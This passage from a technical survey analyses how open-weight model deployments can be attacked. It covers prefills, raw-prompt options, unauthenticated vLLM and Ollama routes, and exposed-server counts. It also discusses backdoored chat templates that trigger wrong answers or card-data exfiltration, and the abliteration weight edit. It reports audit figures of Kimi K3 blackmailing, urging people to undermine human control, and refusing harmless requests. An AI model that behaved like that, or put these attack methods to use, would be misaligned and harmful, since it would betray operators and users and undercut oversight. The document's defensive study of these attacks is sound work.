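Within the limits of their hardware and skill, people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can skip the chat template, input vectors instead of tokens, edit the weights to remove refusals, and leave out any filter.

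Commercial hosts vary widely in how much of the prompt they let callers control. Amazon Bedrock rejected prefills for two open models in Trend Micro's test, while DeepSeek accepts them on its own service. Cloudflare has a "raw" option that turns off the chat template. The option is off by default, but an attacker who calls the API can turn it on in the request.

A commercial host knows something about its customers and can ban them. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how OpenAI revoked the audit's API key for prohibited biological use after Agarwal sent it test questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI revoked the key about two days after the first question and had answered nearly all the questions by then. A ban like this limits how long someone can misuse a service, but it doesn't prevent the first answers.

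Sharing a server can also reveal what other customers write. To save time, vLLM keeps its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way. A caller who correctly guesses the start of someone else's prompt gets the first token of the answer sooner. The vLLM project cites research in which eight matching tokens were enough to tell a right guess from a wrong one almost perfectly. An attacker could use this to test guesses about another customer's system message, which is usually the part of the prompt the attacker doesn't know. Adding a secret value to each customer's requests prevents this, but vLLM leaves that to whoever sends the requests. Someone who can only type into a text box can't use this attack, because their text comes after the system message.

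Wrapping messages in a chat template protects a product most when its users can only type into a text box. If the bookshop runs Llama-3.1-8B behind its website, a customer can't prefill the answer or delete the standing instruction. But the customer can download the same model, guess roughly what the instruction is, and try thousands of messages at home, where the bookshop can't see the failures, before pasting one into the website. With a closed model, the customer would have to send every attempt through the host, which could notice a run of strange messages.

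### What a caller can change in vLLM

A vLLM server has a chat route, which applies the template, and a completions route, which takes a plain string. Requests to the chat route can also contain several fields that alter the formatted prompt, according to vLLM's documentation of the request format:

| Request | Effect on the formatted prompt | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Completions route | The caller writes the whole string | Any caller |
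| `continue_final_message` | The last message stays open and the model continues it | Any caller |
| `add_generation_prompt`, switched off | The assistant header disappears | Any caller |
| `chat_template` | The caller's template replaces the server's | Only if the operator allows it |
| `chat_template_kwargs` | The caller passes extra values to the template | Any caller, with limits since 2025 |

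`continue_final_message` lets the caller prefill the assistant's reply. It defaults to `false`, but the caller can set it to `true` in a request without the operator enabling anything on the server. The caller must also set `add_generation_prompt` to `false`, since a new assistant header would interrupt the open message.

The restriction on templates came from a security fix. Templates are small programs written in Jinja, a language with loops, so a caller could send one that kept the server busy until it ran out of processor time or memory. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) dates the advisory to October 7, 2025. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, explains how callers could still supply a template when the `chat_template` field was blocked. The server put its own template into a list of settings and then copied the caller's extra values over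 that list, so a template among those values would replace the server's.

vLLM 0.11.0 fixed both routes. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-61620*, an analysis by a security company, the server now rejects a request with its own template unless the operator has turned on a setting called `trust_request_chat_template`. It also removes templates from the extra values. Red Hat, which distributes a version of vLLM, lists the setting as off by default. A related flaw took slightly longer to fix. Until version 0.11.1, other extra values could still tie up the server for long periods, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62426*.

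The 2025 advisory treats a caller's template only as a threat to availability. Its severity score of 6.5 out of 10 includes no effect on confidentiality or integrity. But an altered template can also make a model stop refusing, as Shen and colleagues' search showed on twelve open models. The fix blocks that attack on the chat route, perhaps unintentionally, but a caller with access to the completions route can still write out the altered format by hand.

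### Routes without a key

vLLM's API key protects only routes whose addresses start in certain ways, and the unprotected route to the same inference functions is `/invocations`. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, tested this on vLLM 0.33.0 in November 2026. The chat route rejected a request without a key, and `/invocations` accepted the same request.

Other routes that don't require a key let a caller pause the server, cancel requests in progress or update the model's weights. A caller who can update the weights controls much more than the model's input. vLLM also has a second interface, gRPC, which has no authentication but is off unless the operator turns it on.

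vLLM tells operators not to rely on the key and to put a proxy in front of the server that forwards only approved routes. Chaudary closed the gap this way. However, a proxy that approves the whole chat route still lets prefills through, because a prefill is a field inside an ordinary chat request. To stop prefills, the proxy has to read each request and reject that field. It may also need to check how the server handles a conversation that ends with an assistant message.

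One route that reveals the server's chat template is off by default. Keeping it off protects little on an unmodified open model, whose template is public, but matters more when an operator has written private instructions into the template. Even with that route off, `/tokenize` may reveal the template. It turns text into tokens without requiring a key, and OSV's entry on the later flaw shows that it has accepted extra values for the template, as the chat route does. A caller could probably send it a short conversation and convert the resulting tokens back into text.

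### Ollama's equivalents

Ollama is simpler to set up and gives the caller more control. Ollama says its local API requires no authentication. According to its current reference, a request can set `raw` to skip the template or `system` to supply a system message. An older version of the documentation, Ollama's *API*, also lists a `template` field that replaces the template for one request. The current reference omits this field, but servers may still accept it. In the chat route, the caller assigns every message's role, including assistant and tool.

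Anyone who can reach the same API can also download, copy, create or delete models. Since a new model can have its own system message, an outsider could change how the assistant behaves for its owner.

Ollama relies on network restrictions to block outsiders. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to other machines and, without a firewall, to the whole internet. Even the local default is not a complete barrier. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows set-up in which a web page could have reached the unprotected API through the visitor's browser and planted lasting instructions.

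### How many servers are exposed

In January 2026, *Silent Brothers*, from the security company SentinelLABS, reported the results of 293 days of internet scans carried out with Censys, a firm that maps internet-connected machines. The scans found a cumulative total of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries, but most appeared only intermittently, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The total may also count some machines more than once, because home internet addresses change. The 23,000 persistent hosts are therefore a better guide to how many servers an attacker could depend on.

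Later counts used different methods. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Rapid7, another security company, found 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026. A one-day scan isn't comparable to a 293-day total, so the lower number doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of all kinds and found that only 2% required a login. Mysterium sells privacy software and so has an interest in alarming figures, but the lack of a login fits Ollama's design.

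The hosts in the SentinelLABS survey mostly ran familiar models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families, in that order, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Researchers have tested many of the attacks described earlier on models of these families and sizes, so those results are more relevant to these hosts than to the newest commercial models.

At least 201 hosts had a system message instructing the model to ignore its safety rules, so a visitor to one of them may not need a jailbreak. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only messages exposed through the API. Many of these hosts used the same wording, which suggests that their operators copied it.

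### What intruders do with them

The survey measured only how many servers strangers could use. To find out how many they did use, researchers look for traces of outside use on real servers or set up decoys.

Rapid7 checked the lists of models that open servers publish and found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). According to Cornelißen, the lists on 3,091 servers contained markers that someone seems to have left, some with the server's own address in the name. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address. These traces are good evidence that strangers can write to the servers and often do. They don't show whether anyone used the models for harm, and a marker could come from someone who was only checking which servers were open.

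Traffic to decoy servers suggests that most visitors are only checking what is available. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys run by Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, that imitated vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to other models. In four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. About three quarters of the requests only gathered information about the servers, such as which models were available. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, asked a model to generate anything.

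*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a supply chain in which criminals find exposed model servers, check that they work and resell access to them. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* reports that the campaign also aimed to steal data and reach other internal systems. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026.

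In other attacks, the AI server is mainly a way into the machine or the network. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders who exploited a LiteLLM gateway, collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers have built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them for similar purposes. A chat template does not defend against any of this. A thief who wants computing power can send ordinary prompts, and the template will format them as usual.

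All of these figures come from companies that sell security products, and a decoy that looks badly configured may attract different visitors from a real server. Still, they are strong evidence that strangers access exposed servers. There is much less evidence that they do so to get around refusals. One visitor to Vectoral's decoys did send a message claiming that all of the model's safety measures were disabled, but this was an ordinary plain-text jailbreak, even though the server appeared to allow far more control.

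### Why attack a copy of a public model

An attacker who could run the model at home needs some reason to use another person's copy. One is size. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released as an open-weight model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights alone take up

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

or 1.4 terabytes. That would fill 18 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before the model has processed a word. Few people own such a machine. They can rent one and regain full control of the prompt, but it is far simpler to pay a commercial host for each request. What commercial hosts accept is therefore most important for the largest models. A host that allows prefills lets a customer use attacks like the short one that got past Kimi K3.1 Pro.

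Exposed Ollama servers probably attract criminals because they offer large amounts of free computing, not because the models are too large for criminals to run themselves. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 7 gigabytes for its weights, which fits on many gaming computers. SentinelLABS points to spam, phishing and disinformation, where a criminal needs a great deal of text and the server's owner pays for the electricity.

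Attackers may also use exposed servers to stay anonymous. A commercial host keeps accounts and can look for abuse, while an exposed server's owner may never check who uses it. Many exposed servers are on home or mobile networks, whose addresses websites tend to trust. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could route malicious traffic through them so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. To do this, an attacker would need a tool on the server that connects to other sites, or some other way to control the machine, because a model that only returns text can't relay traffic.

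It is unclear how many hosts have tools that an outsider could use to open files or contact other systems. Over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk in its survey. But in Ollama's API, the caller supplies the list of tools, the model replies with a request to use one, and some other program has to carry it out. Advertising tool calling means that the model can write these requests, but the host may have nothing that acts on them. The 48% is therefore at best an upper limit on the share of hosts with such tools, and the real share could be much lower.

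A server that runs only a model has no customer records to reveal. Such records become reachable when an application connects the model to a document store that holds them. SentinelLABS found some combinations of models that suggest such connections. Products that users reach through a text box are more likely to have them, because people often build these products to give the model access to documents.

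How much the public weights matter depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants general instructions for making a weapon gains little from tricking the bookshop's assistant if a downloaded copy of the same model will provide them. But no downloaded copy contains other customers' addresses, so an attacker who wants those has to attack the bookshop. The public weights help this attacker prepare, but wrapping input in the chat template still limits what the attacker can send.

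### Fine-tuned derivatives

Many operators train an open model further on their own data. The attacker then knows the base model's weights but not the ones the operator is using. Let $\theta$ be the base weights and $\Delta$ the changes made by the extra training. If the attacker finds a suffix $z$ on the base model, its loss on the derivative is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(z; \theta + \Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(z; \theta) + \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(z; \theta) \cdot \Delta.$$

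The suffix should keep working if the last term is small, which is likely when the training made small changes unrelated to the attack, such as teaching the bookshop's assistant a friendlier tone. But training a model to ignore planted instructions is meant to raise the loss of such attacks. The formula is also unreliable when $\Delta$ is large, and a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

The transfer test on Meta-SecAlign-8B gives some support to this view, since only the suffix from a related Llama model worked. But that suffix came from a model with a similar defence, so the test doesn't show how well a suffix from the plain base model would have worked. It also covered only one target.

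A derivative may be easier to attack than its base. After Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2 on harmless mathematics problems, it complied with more harmful requests even without an attack. An operator who relies on the base model's published safety results could miss this change. Jailbreaks in ordinary language may transfer between models more easily than suffixes optimized with gradients, since they don't depend on exact weights. One public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

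Keeping the new weights secret offers less protection if the server returns token probabilities. Ollama can return the most likely tokens and their probabilities at each position of the answer, and vLLM can also return probabilities for the tokens in the prompt. An attacker can start with a suffix developed on the base model and use these probabilities to adapt it to the derivative.

Compression is a more common alteration. To fit models on ordinary hardware, most operators in the SentinelLABS survey used copies with less precise weights, and 72% of the compressed or reduced-precision formats it recorded were 4-bit. These copies differ slightly from the original release, but an attacker can usually download the same ones. One format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of hosts. SentinelLABS worries that a single flaw in how such copies process certain tokens could affect much of the network at once.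 It doesn't report any such flaw, but the uniformity does let attackers reuse more of their preparation.

### Kimi K3 on two hosts

A model can behave very differently from one host to another, even with identical weights. Agarwal tested Kimi K3 in August 2026 through Moonshot's own service and through Together, an American company that hosts open models. Of the two, only Moonshot ran a filter in front of the model.

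| Test | Moonshot: filter, reasoning on | Together: no filter, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmails someone in a role-play | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tries to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Tries to persuade people of something plainly harmful | 0% | 58% |
| Honesty score under pressure, from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 70% | 4.0% |
| Refuses an unsafe request | 98% | 86.5% |

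Agarwal tested Moonshot's service with reasoning on and Together's with reasoning off, so the comparison can't show how much the filter and reasoning each contributed to the results. Separating them would take two more tests, one with the filter and no reasoning and one with reasoning and no filter. Reasoning could plausibly account for a good part of the gap in blackmail and persuasion. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 complied with harmful requests more often when its reasoning was off, although that was a different model and test.

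The refusals of harmless requests are easier to interpret. On Moonshot's service, most of these requests came back with an empty answer, and Agarwal infers that the filter stopped them. This seems right, because a model normally produces text when it refuses. On Together, the model itself refused few harmless requests. The percentages are less certain, since an appendix to the audit lists other figures for the same test without explanation.

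If the filter did cause most of the empty answers, it made Moonshot's service much less useful to honest users. Both attackers and people with harmless questions that sound dangerous would have good reason to choose Together, because Moonshot's filter protects Moonshot's service but not copies of the model that other companies host.

Agarwal sent both hosts single messages with default settings and used no prefills or raw prompts, so the audit doesn't test wrapping. K3 did well on a standard set of jailbreaks, scoring 0.048, close to GPT-4o's 0.053 (lower is safer). That score applies to attacks written in the user's message. It doesn't measure how the same weights would behave on a host that let the caller start the answer, the condition under which the later K3.1 Pro failed.

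### Fixing a flaw after release

When Anthropic decided that prefills were too risky, it stopped accepting them on its newer models, and the change applied to every customer of those models at once. Nobody can do this for an open model, because its developer can train a better version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Companies that have made derivatives would also have to repeat their own training on the new version to benefit from it.

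Other parties can fix some problems without new weights. The vLLM project changed who can supply a template, which protected operators once they updated to version 0.11.0. A commercial host can turn off raw prompts and prefills for all its customers in an afternoon. The bookshop can put a proxy in front of its server and limit which orders the assistant can look up.

Exposed home servers are the hardest case. A cloud company can shut down a machine or contact the customer who rents it, but no one has that power over a computer in someone's home. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network for 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. It recommends that labs monitor their models after release and help coordinate responses to misuse. That might get warnings to operators faster, but operators who don't know their servers are public are unlikely to read them.

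How much these fixes achieve depends again on what the attacker wants. Let $D$ be the set of copies an attacker can use, and let $V_d$ be the chance of success with the best input that copy $d$ accepts. For someone who wants dangerous information that any copy could give, the relevant figure is

$$\max_{d \in D} V_d.$$

Fixing one copy doesn't lower this maximum while an equally vulnerable copy remains, and anyone with enough hardware can keep running the old weights indefinitely. For someone who wants the bookshop's customer records, only the $V_d$ of the bookshop's own assistant matters. The bookshop can lower that itself, even if every other copy stays the same.

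## Templates supplied by an attacker

A chat template protects a deployment only if whoever wrote it is trustworthy. So far, the danger has come from people who send text to the bookshop's server, and the template has been part of the defence. But if the bookshop runs an open-weight model, it probably downloaded the template together with the weights, and not necessarily from the model's developer. Anyone who redistributes a model can rewrite its template, and the bookshop's own server will then apply the new version to every customer's message. (A template that a caller sends with a request affects only that request.)

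### A program inside the model file

People who run open models on their own machines often use GGUF files, which hold the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template in one file. Developers usually release only full-precision weights, and volunteers make the compressed GGUF versions that most people run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates among them.

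The template is a program that runs on every request, so it can check what the messages contain and add text. Legitimate templates do this too; for example, Qwen2.5 has a default system message that tells the model who created it, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*. An attacker needs only a tool that edits the file's metadata to add a malicious instruction instead. The weights don't change, so checking them won't detect the edit.

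A malicious template can also run code on the host's computer if the software that loads it has a security flaw. In 2024, a security researcher found that a popular library for running GGUF files let a template execute any code. infosecge's *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template* describes a similar 2026 flaw in SGLang, another serving program. Software can prevent these attacks by restricting what a template may do. Those restrictions don't stop a template from adding an instruction to the prompt, because templates need to add text to work normally.

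### Backdoors with a trigger

Fogel and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish a file and do nothing else. The file's template contains a backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. If $T$ is the original template, $\tau$ the trigger and $\pi$ the attacker's instruction, the altered template is

$$T'(s, h, u, a) = \begin{cases} \pi \oplus T(s, h, u, a) & \text{if } u \text{ contains } \tau, \\ T(s, h, u, a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

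The two templates produce identical prompts unless the trigger appears, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. When the trigger does appear, the model receives the attacker's instruction as a system message, before the operator's own. The attacker picks a phrase the intended victims are likely to type anyway, such as a polite request for a precise answer.

The researchers tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, the hidden instruction told the model to answer factual questions wrongly but plausibly. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template and its trigger were both present. With only one of them, accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. The errors were easy to miss. For example, one model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

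In another test, the instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. On average, the models included the link about 90% of the time when it was visible, 81% when it was in an HTML comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without both the altered template and the trigger.

Three of the models also ran on four serving programs: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy with the trigger was between 2.0% and 9.8% in every combination, as expected, because each program ran the same template and so gave the model the same prompt. But some deployments never run the template in the file. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, notes that serving software often has its own templates for common models, while models with features such as tool calling are more likely to need the template they came with.

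The trigger can also be text that the user never typed. In a test with Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, it was a pair of field labels on a checkout page. All four times the agent reached the page, it sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three tasks that never reached the checkout. (The shop and the card were fake.)

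On the AgentDojo benchmark, when the trigger was present, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's action 60.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B 68.9% and Qwen3-8B 19.2%. Without the trigger, no model exceeded 0.8%. Marking outside text with delimiters made no measurable difference, because the malicious instruction was in the system message rather than the outside text. On a second benchmark, one defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

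### Instructions that are always present

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, leave the check for the trigger to the model. Their template adds the same instruction to the system message of every request, telling the model to give a certain answer if the text contains a certain word or sentence. This makes the template simpler but the attack easier to notice:

| | Fogel and colleagues | *BadTemplate* |
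|---|---|---|
| What checks for the trigger | The template | The model |
| Prompt when there is no trigger | Same as with the original template | Contains the hidden instruction |
| What a reviewer could find in the template | A condition that tests the user's text | A fixed instruction |

The attack was tested on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text message is spam. With a trigger word, Llama-3.1-70B output the attacker's chosen category at least 93.9% of the time on four of the five datasets. The rate on the fifth, Amazon product reviews, was 35.6%, compared with 16.7% expected without an attack. Moving the instruction from the system message to the user's message made the attack less effective on all five datasets.

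Llama-3.1-70B sorted ordinary texts about as well as before. But because the instruction is always present, it can interfere even without the trigger. Mistral-Small's accuracy on the spam task fell from 77.3% to 51.8%, barely better than guessing, and an operator would probably notice that drop.

The trigger word also worked 92.5% to 100% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers couldn't change the templates on those hosted services, so they put the instruction in the system message instead. These results show how the models would respond to a malicious template, but an outsider has no way to install one on those services.

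### Does better instruction-following raise the risk?

Both papers argue that models become easier to exploit this way as they get better at following instructions. The model can't tell a hidden instruction in the system message from one the operator wrote, and its training to rank instructions by role puts both above anything the user types. The same training that helps a model ignore a command on the courier's web page helps the attacker when the command comes from the template. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) concludes that the decisive factor is who controls the template, not whether the model is aligned.

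The results only partly support the claim. These are the four series in which Fogel and colleagues tested several sizes, from smallest to largest:

| Series (billions of parameters) | Accuracy when told to answer wrongly | Visible link included | Encoded link included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1, 3, 8, 70) | 19.2%, 10.2%, 7.2%, 0.2% | 39%, 64%, 85%, 100% | 80%, 60%, 0%, 80% |
| Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 72) | 17.2%, 9.8%, 2.0% | 89%, 100%, 100% | 20%, 100%, 60% |
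| Qwen3 (4, 8) | 67.6%, 29.6% | 100%, 100% | 60%, 80% |
| Gemma 2 (2, 9, 27) | 11.0%, 5.2%, 4.6% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 80%, 80%, 60% |

In every series, larger models were more likely to answer wrongly when instructed to. This fits the claim, since larger models generally follow instructions better. But the results for the encoded link show no such pattern, and Qwen3-8B followed the instruction to answer wrongly less often than the older Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-4B included the visible link every time but still answered 67.6% of the factual questions correctly. It could follow hidden instructions, so whether it followed them seems to have depended on their content.

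Qwen3-8B was also the most resistant of the three models in the agent tests. The researchers call this a side effect of its long reasoning, not a safety property. In about 46% of its failures to carry out the attack on AgentDojo, its reasoning covered only the user's task. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens before acting, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. But an agent that sticks to the user's task still protects the user, whatever the reason. The comparison is uneven, because the hidden instructions for the other two models included ready-made tool calls and Qwen3's did not.

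The paper also cites SORRY-Bench as evidence, but that benchmark measures whether models refuse unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of instruction-following. The table that should contain the scores shows refusal rates from a different experiment. The paper acknowledges that it has not established a causal link.

*BadTemplate* relies on the high attack success rates of the hosted models, which it assumes follow instructions better. Among the open models, however, DeepSeek-7B was the least accurate at classifying Amazon reviews and the most vulnerable to the trigger word on that task. The attack succeeded 78.8% of the time, more than twice the rate for Llama-3.1-70B. The attack needs a model that can follow instructions, but among models that can, an operator can't judge the risk from an instruction-following score.

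### What the model hub caught

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and its scans caught none of them. They documented one clean scan with a screenshot and later removed all the models. The scanners look for malware and for files that run code when loaded, but the poisoned template was plain text with ordinary template commands.

Checking the model's page may not reveal a poisoned template either. Fogel found in 2025 that Hugging Face displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean file first and a poisoned one after it. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. The makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

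### Comparing, signing and reviewing templates

An operator can extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it with the developer's original. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that does this and shows every changed line. The comparison would expose both kinds of backdoor, but it also flags many legitimate changes. The community-made *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, for example, lists 25 fixes to the official version. Ignoring small differences reduces false alarms, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that a loose comparison may miss edits that change the meaning.

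An operator who doesn't need any of those fixes can skip the comparison and load the developer's template from a separate file. llama.cpp's server has an option to load a template this way, and the researchers used it to load the poisoned template in the Browser Use test.

A digital signature would let software check who wrote a template and whether anyone has changed it. Fogel and Omer Hofman, a co-author of the 18-model study, have proposed making templates a separate, signable item in CycloneDX, a standard format for listing a product's components, according to the programme of a November 2026 conference run by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation. Attackers can sign templates too, so a signature doesn't show that a template is harmless, and the operator still has to decide whose signatures to accept.

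When there is no trusted original to compare with, someone has to review the template as code. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for a condition that adds a system instruction when the user's message contains certain words. An attacker can disguise this condition, for example by encoding the trigger words, and the *BadTemplate* attack doesn't use one. *c4nary*, an open-source scanner, also flags template text that reads like a hidden instruction, but according to its documentation, rewording can get past any list of suspicious phrases.

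Language models can also review templates. In an early test, Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check 40 malicious templates five times each. It flagged them in only 15 of the 200 checks (7.5%), with no false alarms on clean templates. A current model might do much better.

Trustworthy operators can also use the template to protect their models. Fogel and colleagues wrote one that removes any role markers the user typed and labels the user's message as untrusted. Together with a safety-oriented system message, it raised the average refusal rate for jailbreaks from about 61% to 73% across seven models. Llama 3.1, however, refused less often with both measures (63%) than with either alone (70% and 73%).

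### Cases outside research

Three large searches of Hugging Face found no template backdoor that anyone had used against real users:

| Search | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) | Over 116,000 GGUF models, checked for templates that execute code | One dangerous template, a researcher's demonstration |
| Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time* | About 156,000 GGUF files listed in January 2026 | No malicious templates |
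| *c4nary* | 137,698 templates from 192,032 repositories | 24 repositories with templates that execute code and 4 with behavioural backdoors, all apparently tests or research |

The four behavioural backdoors show that people have uploaded working examples. In one, the template adds a link to the conversation and tells the model to keep the instruction secret. The repository has "test" in its name, and the scanner's documentation reports no victims.

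None of these searches could rule out a real attack. The 2024 search looked only for code execution. Hodgkinson, who works for the software company Splunk, reduced the data to roughly 50 distinct templates. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 three months later, so Hodgkinson's survey may have missed many. The *c4nary* search checked one representative file per repository, but an attacker could put the poisoned template in another. Fogel, whose company sells template scanning, also calls the number of tampered templates in circulation an open question.

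Criminals already use model repositories for other attacks. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The repository delivered password-stealing software through an ordinary script that the victim had to run. A poisoned template doesn't require this step, because the server runs it when someone sends the model a message.

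## Is control of the full prompt a realistic assumption?

The author of a poisoned template never needs access to the victim's server. An attacker who wants to prefill an answer or delete the template does, and sceptics argue that real attackers rarely get it. Their argument has three steps:

1. People reach deployed models through interfaces that wrap their text in a template.
2. The attack requires control that those interfaces deny.
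3. The attack therefore doesn't threaten deployed models.

The conclusion follows only if both premises are true of the same deployment and the same attack.

### Where the premises hold

The second premise is easy to confuse with the first. A server can wrap every message and still let the caller start the model's answer, as these examples show:

| Deployment | Does the server wrap the text? | Does it deny a prefill? |
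|---|---|---|
| The text box of ChatGPT or Claude.ai | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's API, Claude 4.6 and later | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's API | Yes | No |
| A vLLM or Ollama server open to strangers | Unless the caller skips the template | No |
| The attacker's own machine | Only if the attacker wants it to | No |

For prefill attacks, the sceptics' argument holds for the first two rows and fails for the other three. The result is different for other attacks. A suffix found with gradients is ordinary text, so any text box accepts it unless a filter blocks it. Almost no system accepts embedding vectors, because an operator has to enable that option.

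The conclusion also leaves out models that attackers run on their own machines. The argument covers only attacks on a service, and such a model isn't one. But if it helps its owner make a weapon, the victims are other people. So someone can believe that prefills pose no danger to the bookshop's assistant and still worry about their use on the same model at home.

### How researchers draw the line

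In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Semantically Relevant Nested Scenarios with Targeted Toxic Knowledge*, Xu, Gao and Dou (2025) call white-box attacks "not applicable to real-world deployment scenarios". They point out that commercial APIs don't reveal gradients, the search often takes thousands of passes through the model, and the resulting prompts may read badly or fail on other versions. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) also calls black-box attacks more realistic because users of proprietary models can't see the weights.

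Both papers describe closed models, and their reasons don't apply to open ones. Even against a closed model, the attacker needs gradients only while searching for a prompt, and can search on a different model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore excludes attackers who can see inside the target, but includes prompts produced on other models by methods that need this access. This is a sensible rule for a text-only service, although the evidence that these prompts still work on the newest commercial models is weak.

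*Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that white-box attacks may be unrealistic because large models need expensive machines and most people use proprietary services. But an attacker doesn't have to use what most people use, and many open models run on a gaming computer. The paper also considers tampering with the start of an answer unsuitable for real settings, on the grounds that it requires access to the model's raw output scores. Some methods do require this, but a prefill is only text in a request, and several commercial APIs accepted prefills at the time.

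*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows attackers who know the weights but excludes prefilling and fine-tuning (further training), in order to cover jailbreaks that come from the model's own behaviour rather than from outside manipulation. This distinction is hard to maintain, because an optimised suffix is also outside manipulation, and the model itself writes everything that follows a prefill. The rule fits the bookshop customer who searches for a suffix on a downloaded copy and pastes it into the website, but not someone who runs the whole attack at home and has no reason to avoid prefills.

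Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open-weight models against an attacker who can only send text to an API and read the replies. They consider this realistic for both commercial and open-weight models accessed through a server. This is true of many hosts, but they ran their own tests on Ollama, whose API would let a caller skip the chat template. Anyone who reached that server would therefore have had more control than the attacker in their study.

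Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI assume that anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its responses, since this takes very little code. They argue that a company can add filters around a closed model, but a person who downloads a model can leave them out, so only the model's own training can stop that person. They add that several providers' APIs also support prefills.

Shen and colleagues make a similar argument about attacks on the template, which defences aimed at the user's wording don't cover. They also claim that prompt injection lets attackers tamper with templates in commercial services. Their tests support a weaker claim, because text that imitates a template doesn't change the real one.

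Much of this disagreement would disappear if every paper specified the deployment it covers. FAR.AI and Xu, Gao and Dou can both be right, because FAR.AI is discussing downloaded models and Xu, Gao and Dou are discussing closed services. The dispute about open-weight models behind an API is more substantial. Whether an attacker can control the full prompt in that case depends on which fields the host accepts, which a researcher can check by sending a request.

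### Why not just remove the refusals?

Another objection is that people who run open models do control the whole prompt but don't need input attacks, because they also have the weights and can remove the refusals permanently.

Abliteration is the usual way to do this. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, describe the standard recipe. The attacker runs the model on a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts, averages its internal values at the last token for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a vector $r$, called the refusal direction. The attacker then changes every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's main internal state:

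$$W \leftarrow W - r r^{\top} W.$$

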